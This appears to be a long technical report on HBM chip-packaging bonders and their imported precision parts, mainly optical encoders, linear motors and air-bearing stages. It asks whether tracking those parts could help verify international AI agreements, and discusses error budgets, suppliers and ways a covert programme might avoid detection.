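# Imported Precision Parts in Chip-Packaging Machines and Their Use in Verifying AI Agreements

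## How a chip bonder works and why its parts might be watched

A bonder is a machine that picks up a chip, aligns it and joins it to another chip, a wafer or a substrate (the base that carries a finished chip). Memory makers use bonders to stack thin memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Most AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, have HBM beside them. Several researchers have proposed that an international agreement on AI should track chipmaking machines, so that governments would notice if one of them prepared to make accelerators in secret. Tracking bonders stops working once a state can build its own. But a domestically built bonder may still depend on foreign position sensors, motors, cameras and heaters. If it does, governments could watch the trade in those parts instead.

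### Why accelerators need stacked memory

An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. HBM eases the problem with a very wide connection. According to Digital Citizen's *SK Hynix Details Next Generation HBM Packaging With Hybrid Bonding*, HBM4 from the Korean memory maker SK hynix has up to 2,048 data lines per stack, each running at up to 8 gigabits a second, which works out to about 2 terabytes a second. That many lines need very short, fine wiring, so the stack sits right next to the accelerator on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wires between them.

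The stack has a base die (a die is a bare chip) at the bottom and dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top. Vertical conductors called through-silicon vias carry signals up and down through the dies. SK hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 vias and 16,148 tiny contacts, or micro-bumps, on a part measuring 12.8 by 11 millimetres, according to company figures reported by the technology site ServeTheHome. The company already produces stacks of 12 dies and is qualifying stacks of 16. Both must fit under a height limit of 775 micrometres. To fit 16 dies, SK hynix thins each DRAM wafer to 30 micrometres, less than half the thickness of a human hair, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. Sixteen such dies take up 480 micrometres, which leaves 295 for the base die and all the joints.

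*Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes step by step how one team built test stacks of this type. The team grew copper pillars with solder caps on the memory and logic wafers. The pillars on the memory dies were 20 micrometres across, with a pitch (centre-to-centre distance) of 40 micrometres. The team then fixed each wafer to a temporary carrier, thinned it to 50 micrometres and plated copper pads on the thinned side, where the pillars of the next die would land. It removed the memory wafer from its carrier, laminated a filler film over the pillars and cut the wafer into dies. A bonder then stacked the dies on the logic wafer. Afterwards, the team used an X-ray microscope to check the joints for voids, solder that had failed to wet its pad and off-centre bumps.

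### One cycle of a thermocompression bonder

Thermocompression bonding, or TCB, joins chips by pressing them together while heating and then cooling the solder or metal contacts. The older and cheaper method is to place many chips on their substrates and send the whole batch through an oven. This heats each package throughout, and the package warps because its materials expand at different rates. A TCB machine handles one chip at a time, heats it from above and holds it flat under pressure while the solder melts.

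This care makes the machine slower. *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put an advanced TCB tool at about $1.25 million and 500 to 1,000 dies an hour, compared with about $450,000 and 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour for an ordinary placement tool. Those prices predate 12-high HBM, so they are only a rough guide now. Memory makers accept the slower machine because very thin dies bend too easily for the oven method.

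SK hynix is a partial exception. Tom's Hardware reports that for 12-high stacks of the previous generation, Samsung and Micron used thermocompression with a film between the dies, while SK hynix used mass reflow. TrendForce describes mass reflow as melting the bumps between the stacked chips and then filling the gaps with a protective moulding material. But SK hynix also buys thermocompression bonders, and TrendForce names the Korean firm Hanwha Semitech as a major supplier of them. A state that copied the SK hynix method would still need a machine to place thin dies accurately, though it could probably use a simpler heater.

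The *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* is a good machine for following a single bonding cycle because its Dutch maker, Besi, publishes detailed specifications.

**Pick.** The diced wafer arrives on a film stretched over a frame. A camera with a 12 by 12 millimetre field of view finds the next die, and an ejector pushes it up from the film. A flip arm takes the die, turns it over and presents it to the bond head, the moving assembly that holds, aligns, presses and heats the die.

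**Align.** An up-looking camera photographs the underside of the die, and a substrate camera photographs the place where it should go. Each sees an area of 2.0 by 1.6 millimetres, because a narrow view gives finer detail. Software compares the images and calculates the correction. Three actuators then move the head sideways (X), forwards or backwards (Y) and in rotation (theta), and two more (A and B) tilt the die until it lies parallel to its target, to within 2 micrometres over a width of 10 millimetres. Each movement needs a motor to produce it and a sensor to measure it. To correct an error of half a micrometre, the machine must be able to move by half a micrometre as well as detect the error.

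**Press.** Two more axes (Z and W) control the bond, bringing the total to seven. The head can apply 3 to 250 newtons, and the operator can set it to regulate force, height or both at once. Height matters because molten solder no longer holds the die up, so a head that kept pushing would squeeze the solder out towards neighbouring joints. Spread over 20,000 joints, the full 250 newtons is about 12 millinewtons each, roughly the weight of 1.25 grams. A slightly tilted die would load some joints heavily and leave others barely touching.

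A heater in the bond tool heats up at 200 °C a second and can reach 420 °C. A sensor tracks the temperature while the controller follows a set curve. Besi allows the temperature to vary by 5 °C either way across the tool. The head then cools at 100 °C a second, still holding the die in place, and releases it once the solder has set. The next die goes on top. With two bond heads, the machine handles up to 1,000 dies an hour, and its speed depends heavily on how fast the heads can heat and cool.

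Besi specifies placement to within 2 micrometres at three sigma. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 997 placements in 1,000 fall within that limit. This is easily accurate enough for pillars 20 micrometres wide.

Hybrid bonding leaves much less room for misalignment. It joins chips directly, copper to copper and oxide to oxide, without solder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) describes it as necessary once the pitch falls to 10 micrometres or less. The polished surfaces stick together on contact and a later heat treatment completes the bond, so the machine's main job is to place the chip accurately rather than to heat it. The Besi hybrid bonder that Woychik and colleagues used has an accuracy specification of under 200 nanometres, ten times tighter than the TCB machine's, and they put the target for modern machines below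 50 nanometres. *YAP+* (2025), a model of hybrid-bonding yield, recommends keeping total misalignment within half the diameter of the lower copper pad. For a pad 1 micrometre wide, that allows half a micrometre for all sources of error combined.

HBM makers have not yet had to switch to hybrid bonding. SK hynix has verified it on 12-layer stacks, a company engineer said in April 2026, but Digital Today reports that cost remains a problem. The company has told investors that it will keep its present process through 16-high HBM4 and its successor, HBM4E, according to TrendForce. TCB machines will therefore probably remain the main concern for the next few years.

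### The placement error budget

A bonder's accuracy depends on many parts at once. Woychik and colleagues write of a "combined error budget" that includes stage accuracy, thermal drift (the movement of parts as they warm up), die warpage and the repeatability of the pickup tool. To draw up such a budget, an engineer estimates each error separately and then combines them. When the errors are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of squares:

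total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

The total is smaller than a plain sum because independent errors partly cancel. On one placement, the stage may stop slightly too far left while the camera misreads slightly to the right. Suppose three sources contribute errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 micrometres. Their squares, 0.25, 0.25 and 1.0, add up to 1.5, and the square root of that gives a total error of about 1.2 micrometres. Plain addition would have given 2.0.

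The table shows what happens to this imaginary machine when its builder changes parts.

| Change | Errors (micrometres) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A 0.5 part becomes perfect | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.1 |
| A 0.5 part becomes twice as bad | 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 |
| The 1.0 part becomes twice as bad | 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 | 2.1 |
| All three become twice as bad | 1.0, 1.0, 2.0 | 2.4 |

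Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight. A state that has to replace a foreign part with a domestic one that has twice the error may hardly notice the difference if the part contributed little to the total error. With a limit of 2 micrometres, a part with an error of 0.5 micrometres could get more than three times worse, to about 1.66, before the machine failed its specification. Losing access to a single precision component will therefore delay a foreign bonder programme only if that component dominates the error budget or if other components get worse at the same time.

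Hybrid bonding leaves less room for error. Three equal errors of 0.1 micrometres combine to 0.17, close to the limit of 0.2, and the machine exceeds that limit if any one of them grows beyond 0.14. The same imported part could therefore be replaceable in a TCB machine but indispensable in a hybrid bonder.

The formula can understate or overstate the total error. As a machine warms up, several parts may shift the same way at once, and such linked errors add up more like a plain sum. A builder can also measure an error that repeats exactly and subtract it in software, so a position scale with a constant flaw does much less harm than one whose readings wander. Skill in calibration and alignment can therefore replace some good hardware, and customs lists can't track that skill. Besi includes automatic calibration in its standard software, and Woychik and colleagues improved the placement of their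 hybrid bonder by 55 nanometres in one direction and 76 in the other by changing only the alignment method.

Missing the budget also lowers yield long before it stops production. If 99 percent of placements succeed, about 89 percent of 12-high stacks will have every die placed successfully. If 97 percent succeed, only 69 percent will. With losses like that, a commercial memory maker would struggle to compete, but a government that wanted the memory badly enough might accept throwing away more dies.

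### Tracking machines to verify an agreement

Equipment-based verification means checking compliance with an agreement by accounting for the machines needed to break it. Makers report each machine they sell, buyers declare where it is, and inspectors compare both lists with the machines they find in the factory. A machine that was sold but appears at no declared site is a warning sign. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) described a hypothetical system of this kind, with accountancy reports on advanced chipmaking machines both upstream in the supply chain and at chip factories, or fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) added that inspecting the machines directly is useful because an inspector who knows which ones a fab contains can tell fairly easily what kinds of chip it could make.

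Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the idea more weight in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume an adversary with the resources of a major state, willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. Even so, they think tracking critical equipment, such as the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, could probably prevent covert chip production for years, provided no alternative way of producing chips becomes viable. Home-built bonders would be a step towards such an alternative.

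A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a full draft treaty. Its definition of chip manufacturing equipment covers machines that "fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips" and names advanced-packaging equipment, which includes bonders. The treaty also lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor. Its rules on equipment are stricter than those on chips. A party may normally sell chips to another party, with tracking, but a sale of equipment needs the consensus of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China. Sales to states outside the agreement face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rules on equipment on the grounds that AI chips are typically useful for a few years, while the machines go on producing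 chips for many more, and a country could join, build up its production and then leave.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and found export controls on fab equipment in only two. They argue that tracking such equipment alongside chips "would strengthen fab controls as the threshold lowers further". The threshold is the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. It falls as AI developers learn to do more with less computing power, so a smaller and simpler fab becomes dangerous, and a smaller fab is easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten see equipment tracking as useful but secondary, because they expect inspectors to lose the ability to find hidden stocks of existing chips well before covert fabs become the main problem.

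Bonders currently suit such tracking because so few firms sell them. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea took 71.2 percent of HBM bonder revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures from the research firm TechInsights that Hanmi published and Asia Business Daily reported. SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, had 13.1 percent, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics had 5.6 percent each. Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million implies a market of about $350 million over nine months, which is tiny for chipmaking. Hanwha Semitech also competes with Hanmi, and *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents* (Wang, 2026) describes their dispute in a Seoul court over TCB designs. For hybrid bonders, TrendForce lists Besi and ASMPT among the leaders, with Hanwha Semitech and LG Electronics developing their own.

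These makers also have reason to know their customers. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Hanmi's warning that demand could outstrip supply from 2027, and a large unexplained order would stand out in a queue. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Hanmi has one model for HBM4 and plans a wider one for 2027, so a copy of today's machine may soon be a generation behind. Once a bonder has left the factory, it is easy to hide. The Besi machine is 1.6 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and under 2 metres tall, and satellites cannot see it inside a building. The best time to detect a bonder is therefore when it is sold, but checking sales would miss a home-built machine.

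A bonder's parts might be watched, but none of these proposals extends to them. Scher and Thiergart come closest, suggesting in an appendix that "raw materials and component parts" be tracked, from EUV machines to clean-room components. They rate the feasibility as medium, expect it to take one to three years and leave the details to future work. The draft treaty covers "key inputs" to chip production, which a negotiator could interpret to include parts. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear non-proliferation treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" as a precedent for controlling equipment, but they do not apply it to components. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers only critical equipment and materials such as silicon wafers.

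*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of controlled items that includes components, but only for machines other than bonders. These components include Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers for lithography systems, and quartz and silicon carbide pieces for process chambers. The register lists hybrid bonders and HBM equipment as whole machines. Nothing in the paper suggests that bonder parts were considered and rejected.

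### When a part is worth watching

A chokepoint is a product that a state needs, cannot soon make itself and can buy from only a few suppliers. A second-tier chokepoint is a machine part that fits this definition, rather than the machine itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the items on their register as highly concentrated, difficult to replicate and necessary. That description needs one change for bonder parts, because a part with few makers can still have thousands of ordinary buyers. Three conditions then have to hold at the same time.

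- **The bonder needs the part.** It must fail, or lose a ruinous share of its dies, with the next best part in its place. The error budget makes this harder to satisfy than it looks, since a part that contributes little to the total can get much worse before anyone notices.
- **The state cannot soon replace it.** "Soon" depends on how long the agreement has to hold. A part that domestic firms could match in two years would add about two years of warning, and less if the state had filled a warehouse beforehand. Parts are small and each bonder needs only a few of them, so stockpiling is cheap.
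- **Others can see and recognise the sale.** A lens for an EUV machine has one obvious use. A motor or a position sensor may go into a machine tool, a printer or a medical scanner, and a supplier that ships thousands of them a year cannot pick out the few dozen bound for a bonder workshop unless something about the part, the order or the buyer is unusual.

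## Optical encoders

An optical encoder measures position by reading fine marks on a scale. In a bonder, the scale is a strip of glass, glass ceramic or steel that runs along an axis, and a small readhead reads it without touching it. A research director at ASMPT, which makes bonders, told the British encoder firm Renishaw that a packaging machine can hold up to twenty readheads. Counting the turns of the screw that moves a stage is a less accurate way to measure position. According to *Exposed Linear Encoders* (2021), a catalogue from the German maker HEIDENHAIN, the screw heats up, has an uneven thread and loses a little movement each time it reverses. A bonder that works to a few micrometres therefore needs encoders of some kind, and whether they are a chokepoint depends on how good they have to be.

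### From a grating to a position

The scale carries a grating, a row of evenly spaced lines. When the lines are 10 to 200 micrometres apart, HEIDENHAIN's readheads work by casting shadows. A light shines through a second grating inside the readhead. Light reaches a sensor when the gaps in the two gratings line up and is blocked when lines cover the gaps. As the axis moves, the brightness at the sensor rises and falls in a smooth wave.

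Finer lines blur the shadows, because light spreads out as it passes through narrow gaps. HEIDENHAIN uses this spreading to read fine gratings. The grating splits the light into several beams, which meet again and interfere. Moving the scale shifts the beams relative to each other, and the brightness rises and falls twice for each line passed. The signal period is the distance the scale moves during one such cycle, so a grating with lines 8 micrometres apart has a signal period of 4 micrometres.

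Counting waves gives the position only to the nearest signal period. To do better, the readhead produces two waves a quarter of a period apart. Plotted against each other, they trace a circle once per period, and the angle around the circle shows how far through the period the axis has moved. This is interpolation:

x = p × (n + φ/360°)

p is the signal period, n is the number of whole periods counted and φ is the angle. With a period of 4 micrometres, a count of 1,000 and an angle of 90°, the axis is at 4,001 micrometres. Electronics that divide each period into 4,000 parts would report position in steps of 1 nanometre.

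An encoder's resolution is the smallest step it reports. Its accuracy is how close the reported position is to the true one, and the error can be much larger than the resolution. A magnifying glass lets someone read a ruler more finely, but the reading will still be wrong if the marks are in the wrong places. HEIDENHAIN's *LIP 471* data sheet gives an interpolation error of ±7 nanometres and random noise of 2 nanometres. The lines themselves may be off by ±175 nanometres within any 5 millimetres of scale, 25 times the interpolation error.

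The table compares five encoders from HEIDENHAIN's 2021 catalogue. The accuracy grade is the largest scale error within any metre. Where an encoder has two grades, the better one is available only on some scales.

| Encoder | Scale | Signal period | Interpolation error | Accuracy grade | Longest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIP 382 | Glass ceramic | 0.128 µm | ±0.01 nm | ±0.5 µm | 270 mm |
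| LIP 281 | Glass ceramic | 0.512 µm | ±0.4 nm | ±1 or ±3 µm | 3,040 mm |
| LIP 6081 | Glass ceramic or glass | 4 µm | ±4 nm | ±1 or ±3 µm | 3,040 mm |
| LIDA 489 | Steel tape | 20 µm | ±45 nm | ±3 or ±15 µm | 6,000 mm |
| LIDA 289 | Steel tape | 200 µm | ±2 µm | ±15 µm | 10,000 mm |

From the bottom of the table to the top, the interpolation error improves by a factor of 200,000, but the accuracy grade improves by a factor of only 30. A nanometre resolution on a data sheet is therefore weak evidence of how accurately a bonder will place a die.

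Bonder makers also care about speed and steadiness. Finer interpolation lowers the encoder's top speed, because the electronics have to keep up with the waves. The LIP 471 can travel at up to 24 metres a minute when its electronics divide each period by five, and up to 12 when they divide it by ten. Steadiness matters because if the reading jitters while the axis is still, the controller corrects for movements that never happened, which heats the motor.

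### Heat

A scale grows as it warms up:

ΔL = αLΔT

ΔL is the growth, α is the material's expansion coefficient, L is the length and ΔT is the temperature change. Steel expands by about 10 parts per million per kelvin, so a 300-millimetre steel scale that warms by 1 kelvin grows by 0.00001 × 300 millimetres, or 3 micrometres. That is more than the 2-micrometre placement tolerance of Besi's thermocompression machine. Ordinary glass is only a little better. HEIDENHAIN's *产品信息 LC 116/LC 196/LC 416/LC 496* (2025), a Chinese-language data sheet, gives 8 parts per million per kelvin for a glass scale, or 2.4 micrometres for the same length and warming. Glass ceramics such as Zerodur, from the German firm Schott, hardly expand. With a coefficient of 0.05 parts per million per kelvin, the scale would grow by 15 nanometres.

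The steel figure overstates the problem for a real bonder. The error comes only from the scale's expansion since the machine's last check against a fixed mark, and only over the distance between the point where the camera measures and the point where the head presses. If those points are 100 millimetres apart and the scale has warmed by 0.2 kelvin since the last check, the error is 0.2 micrometres. A builder can also glue a thin steel tape to a granite base, so that the tape expands with the granite, which warms slowly. A steel scale is probably accurate enough for a thermocompression bonder, but in a hybrid bonder with a total allowance of 0.2 micrometres, a 0.2-micrometre error would use up the whole allowance.

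### Ruling and copying gratings

Manufacturers rule a master scale on a dividing engine, a machine that places one line after another, and then copy it with light. Much as in chipmaking, a worker coats a blank with a light-sensitive layer, exposes it through the master and develops the pattern. HEIDENHAIN uses this process to make lines of metal on gold about 20 micrometres apart and stepped reflective gratings with periods of 2 micrometres or less. Each copy has the master's errors and some of its own.

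Making the master is the hard part. An accuracy of ±1 micrometre over a metre is one part in a million, and a glass master would expand by that much if it warmed by an eighth of a kelvin during ruling. Vibration shifts individual lines, and a blank that bends slightly on its mount stretches the whole pattern. HEIDENHAIN makes its masters and the intermediate copies in a clean room with temperature control and vibration isolation, according to its *Measuring standard*. It also builds nearly all of its production equipment, including the ruling engines, as its Chinese-language general catalogue, *综合样本* (2024), explains. A newcomer would probably have to build much of this equipment too.

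Checking a long scale is almost as hard as making one. A sample certificate in HEIDENHAIN's *Exposed Linear Encoders* records a maximum error of ±0.30 micrometres over 670 millimetres. The certificate gives the measuring machine's uncertainty as 0.040 micrometres plus 0.4 parts per million of the length, which comes to 0.31 micrometres over the full scale, about as large as the error it found. HEIDENHAIN ties these measurements to a stabilised laser and uses a barometer and a humidity meter because the wavelength of laser light in air changes with air pressure and humidity.

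All this protects the makers of long, accurate scales more than it constrains bonder makers, who can use shorter scales. Besi's machine is 1.6 metres long, so its axes are shorter than that, and many of its movements are much shorter still.

### Suppliers to bonder makers

Bonders use precision parts from Britain as well as from the better-known suppliers, Japan, Germany and the United States. Renishaw, based in Gloucestershire, has supplied ASMPT for about 25 years. An older Renishaw account lists its encoders in ASMPT's wire bonders, die bonders and flip-chip bonders, with up to 17 measured axes on a single machine. In many of these machines the scale itself moves back and forth at up to 3 metres a second, so ASMPT wanted the lightest scale it could get and chose a steel tape that weighs 15 grams a metre.

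Neither account covers an HBM bonder. The newer one features a machine that glues chips down with epoxy, though it also mentions advanced packaging equipment. ASMPT is a minor supplier of HBM bonders, and the accounts don't show whose encoders Hanmi, the market leader, uses in its machines.

Renishaw does most of its research and manufacturing in the United Kingdom and has other major plants in Ireland and India, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Renishaw also owns half of RLS, a Slovenian firm whose magnetic encoders are in some ASMPT machines.

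HEIDENHAIN, based in Traunreut, Bavaria, sells to the same industry. Its *Mastering back-end assembly processes* lists die bonders and wire bonders among the uses of the group's encoders. The group's encoder brands include Numerik Jena in Germany and RSF Elektronik and AMO in Austria. HEIDENHAIN (2025) markets one of its brands as "compact, lightweight precision for the semiconductor industry". Its Swiss subsidiary ETEL builds complete motion platforms. HEIDENHAIN advertises one of these, the TELICA HP, for thermocompression and hybrid bonding, with accuracy of 1 micrometre or better at 5,000 units an hour.

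Novanta in the United States and Mitutoyo and Magnescale in Japan also make precision encoders. If controls covered only Japan, Germany and the United States, a buyer could still order from Renishaw, so Britain would have to take part. Austria and Slovenia matter less, but a determined buyer would try suppliers there next.

### Chinese encoders

U-Precision, a Beijing company, makes stages for lithography machines and bonders that join whole wafers. In 2020 it bought British encoders, although it seems like the kind of firm that would use Chinese ones if good ones were available. Renishaw's *現代精密測控的關鍵* (2020), a Chinese-language customer story, describes U-Precision's standard stages as accurate to ±0.5 micrometres and repeatable to ±0.1 micrometres, with Renishaw encoders that resolve 1 nanometre. U-Precision's general manager, Sun Guohua, called encoders one of the most critical parts of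 the company's equipment. Renishaw presented this as a success for Chinese-made equipment, so a machine that its maker calls domestic may well contain imported encoders.

The story is six years old and comes from the supplier, so it is weak evidence about 2026. China has commercial encoder makers, such as Changchun Yuheng Optics, but reliable specifications and market shares for their best linear encoders are hard to find. Published research gives a better idea of what Chinese engineers can do.

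*Development of Miniature Optical Encoder for Precise Displacement Measurement* (Wei, Zhang and Wu, 2021) describes a prototype from Tsinghua University that reads its grating by interference. In a comparison with a capacitive sensor, which measures small distances electrically, the prototype was repeatable to ±30 nanometres. Its reading drifted by 5 nanometres over ten seconds and 70 nanometres over six hours, which is easily steady enough for thermocompression bonding.

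The prototype's weak point is its speed. It met a requirement of 10 millimetres a second, while ASMPT's scales move up to 300 times faster. At 10 millimetres a second, a bond head that travelled 200 millimetres each way would spend 40 seconds moving for each die and could place at most 90 an hour, whereas each of the two heads on Besi's machine places about 500. A secret programme could make up the difference with five or six times as many heads, which would be expensive but possible. Wei and colleagues also do not present 10 millimetres a second as a physical limit, and a commercial firm would work hard to raise the speed.

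Other Chinese groups are working at finer scales. Tongji University's *Self tracing grating interferometer* resolves 0.3 nanometres but moves at no more than 2 millimetres a second. Niu, Wang and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University designed a grating for very fine encoders that sends more than 40 percent of the light into the steeply angled beams such encoders use (*High-order diffraction gratings with an isosceles triangle profile*). Cui, Gao and Li (2025) proposed an instrument for future lithography machines, whose demands far exceed those of any bonder (*Towards multi-dimensional atomic-level measurement*). This work shows that China has the optical knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence that a Chinese factory can make thousands of identical encoders that keep working for years at speed and in dirt.

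### Calibrating a poor scale

A bonder builder may not need an accurate scale, because the machine's controller can correct the scale's errors once they have been measured with a laser interferometer. The interferometer measures distance by counting wavelengths of light reflected from a mirror on the moving stage. The builder moves the axis in small steps, compares the encoder's reading with the interferometer's at each step, and stores the differences in a table. The controller then subtracts the stored error at each position.

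Even a crude correction helps a lot. HEIDENHAIN's catalogue rates several steel tapes at ±15 micrometres, but at ±5 once the electronics correct for a steady stretch along the tape. A table with an entry every millimetre can remove most of the remaining uneven error. It cannot correct for random noise, later changes in temperature, or the interpolation error, which repeats within every signal period and so falls between the entries. The interpolation error is only ±45 nanometres on a tape with a 20-micrometre period, but it is ±2 micrometres, the whole placement tolerance, on a tape with a 200-micrometre period. A builder can therefore tolerate misplaced lines much more easily than widely spaced ones.

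Suppose calibration leaves an error of 0.3 micrometres, interpolation adds 0.045 and temperature adds 0.5. Combined by the root-sum-of-squares rule, these come to about 0.6 micrometres. If the rest of the machine contributes 1.5, the total by the same rule is 1.6, which is within a limit of 2. Under these assumptions, a steel tape with an uncorrected error of ±15 micrometres could be used in a thermocompression bonder after calibration.

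Calibration does create a new dependence on interferometers. ASMPT uses several Renishaw interferometers and one Renishaw calibrator that measures errors in six directions of movement at once. But a builder needs only a few such instruments, however many bonders it makes, and ordinary factories own them. Maintenance staff at ASMPT's plant in Huizhou, in southern China, looked after more than 400 machine tools and used Renishaw calibration equipment to find their errors. The instruments need recalibrating from time to time, and ASMPT sent at least one back to Renishaw. A national metrology institute could presumably recalibrate them too.

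Hybrid bonding tolerates less positioning error. A correction table for one axis corrects movement along that axis, but a stage also tilts and drifts sideways, and these errors change as its guide rails warm up. HEIDENHAIN sells encoders for hybrid bonding that measure up to six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about each), so the controller can correct these errors as they happen. The simplest version, with two readheads on one scale, is accurate to better than 1 micrometre. HEIDENHAIN expects machines that measure more directions to get well below 200 nanometres. Replacing a set of these encoders would be much harder than replacing a single steel tape.

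### Tracing sales

Encoders sell in very large numbers. Renishaw's Position Measurement division, which makes its encoders, had revenue of £207.4 million in the year to June 2025, up from £180.7 million, according to a Renishaw results announcement. *Renishaw returns to five-year high on earnings and special dividend* (Conway, 2026) reports growth of a further 26 percent in the following year. It gives the division's revenue for that year as £207 million, but that is the previous year's figure. Subtracting the other two divisions' revenue from the company total gives about £262 million. The first half accounted for £110.5 million of this (Renishaw, 2026), so second-half revenue was about £151 million.

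Renishaw does not break these figures down into units. At an assumed average price of £500, £262 million would buy about 520,000 encoders, and at £1,000 it would buy about 260,000. A secret programme that built fifty bonders with twenty readheads each would need 1,000 readheads, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent of Renishaw's annual output. The share might be somewhat higher because the division also sells other products, such as laser encoders, but HEIDENHAIN and the Japanese and American makers add to the total supply.

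The order would not look odd either. HEIDENHAIN's catalogue lists circuit-board assembly machines, diamond lathes, grinding machines and measuring microscopes among the uses of its exposed encoders. Demand from chip equipment makers is also rising. Renishaw's *2026 post-close trading update* (2026) reports record quarterly revenue and strong orders from that sector, and Renishaw said in September 2025 that advanced packaging needs more axes per machine.

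One of the Renishaw readheads that ASMPT uses measures 20.5 by 12.7 by 7.85 millimetres, so a stockpile of a thousand, without cables or packaging, would take up about two litres.

Encoder manufacturers often know their first customer. HEIDENHAIN has offices in more than 50 countries, most of them its own subsidiaries. But encoders are often resold inside other equipment. U-Precision puts them in stages that it sells for display panels, glass cutting and 3D imaging as well as for chipmaking, and the encoder maker has no obvious way to tell where each stage ends up. A later section covers encoders in Russian machine tools, which are a harder test of whether suppliers can track their products.

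Serial numbers are more useful once inspectors are inside a factory. The HEIDENHAIN sample certificate lists a part number, a serial number and a chart of that scale's errors. HEIDENHAIN's newer EnDat 3 connection includes an electronic label with information about the encoder and the machine around it. An inspector who found an undeclared bonder could read the numbers and ask the encoder manufacturer for the buyer's name. To prevent this, a careful builder would remove the printed labels and choose encoders that send only plain waves or pulses, with no electronic label. HEIDENHAIN sells these too.

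The encoders for hybrid bonding are the best candidates for monitoring. HEIDENHAIN can deliver them as complete, calibrated assemblies, which requires closer contact with the customer than shipping steel tape. Few companies build machines that need to measure six degrees of freedom to within a fraction of a micrometre, and a new buyer would have to discuss its design with the supplier's engineers.

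## Linear motors and air-bearing stages

Fast bonders often move each axis with a linear motor, an electric motor that produces straight-line force directly, without a screw or belt. Guides, usually steel rails with balls or rollers, keep the movement straight. An air-bearing stage instead floats on a thin film of pressurised air, so it slides almost without friction. Swiss, German, American and Japanese firms make excellent motors and stages. A thermocompression bonder can probably use much slower motors and stages, because it spends most of each cycle heating and cooling the chip.

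### Force from current

A linear motor is like a rotary motor cut open and laid flat. Permanent magnets lie in a row along the axis, with north and south poles alternating, and copper coils slide just above them. The magnetic field pushes sideways on the current in the coils, and the force is proportional to the current:

F = K × I

F is the force in newtons, I is the current in amperes and K is the force constant, which depends on the strength of the magnets and the length of wire in their field. Because the magnets' poles alternate, the drive electronics keep switching the current between three sets of coils so that the force stays in the same direction along the full length of travel.

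A bond head and carriage that together weigh 10 kilograms need 200 newtons of force to accelerate at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. A motor with a force constant of 20 newtons per ampere needs 10 amperes to produce that force. If its coils have a resistance of 2 ohms, they give off 200 watts of heat (the square of the current times the resistance) beside a frame that should stay at a constant temperature. *LDIA2019*, a notice of a talk on linear drives from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a die-bonding gantry from ETEL with water-cooled motors and accelerations of up to 80 metres per second squared. Stronger magnets also limit the heat, because they raise the force constant and the motor needs less current.

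A bonder's vertical movements are short, so it can use a voice-coil motor for them. This motor has a single coil in a magnet, like a loudspeaker. Its force depends on the current, so the controller can also regulate how hard the head presses. ETEL advertises control to within a fraction of a newton without a force sensor.

A motion controller compares the encoder's reading with the planned position thousands of times a second and adjusts the current in each motor to correct any difference. Control is hardest on a gantry, a beam that spans the machine with a motor at each end. If one motor gets slightly ahead, the beam twists and the head misses its target. ACS Motion Control's *Smarter Gantry and MIMO Control for Hybrid Bonding* recommends controlling both motors as a single system, with each correction allowing for its effect on the other end. This method is mostly software, which a supplier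 can tune for a customer's machine.

### Riding on air

In an air-bearing stage, compressed air flows out through fine holes in the pads under the carriage, forms a film only a few micrometres thick and escapes at the pads' edges. When a load pushes the carriage down, the gap narrows, the air escapes less easily and the pressure rises until it balances the load. An average pressure of 2 bar above atmospheric under a round pad 50 millimetres across supports about 390 newtons, the weight of 40 kilograms. PI USA's *Linear Air Bearing Nano-Precision Stage Provides Travel to 750mm* (2023) describes a stage that combines such a bearing with a linear motor and an encoder, neither of which touches the carriage's track.

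The lack of friction helps most at the end of a move. A carriage on steel balls sticks slightly, and when the motor pushes hard enough to free it, it can jump past the target. A floating carriage responds to a very small force. Each pad also averages out the many small bumps it spans in the surface, which makes the travel straighter. PI's Chinese-language brochure *用于电子制造的运动系统* (2018) gives a tilt of as little as 5 microradians over travels of more than 100 millimetres. At that tilt, a bond head hanging 100 millimetres below the guide would shift by half a micrometre (the tilt times the distance). A thermocompression bonder can tolerate that, but a hybrid bonder would have to measure and correct the shift.

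The surface under the pads has to be flat to within a small fraction of the film's thickness, so manufacturers lap granite or ceramic, grinding it with fine abrasive. Newport, an American supplier, sells a ceramic beam that weighs a third as much as a steel one and is three times as stiff as granite. The air has to be free of dust, oil and water, because a 10-micrometre particle will not fit through a 5-micrometre gap and oil clogs the holes. Air consumption rises with the cube of the gap, so surfaces that need a film twice as thick need eight times as much air.

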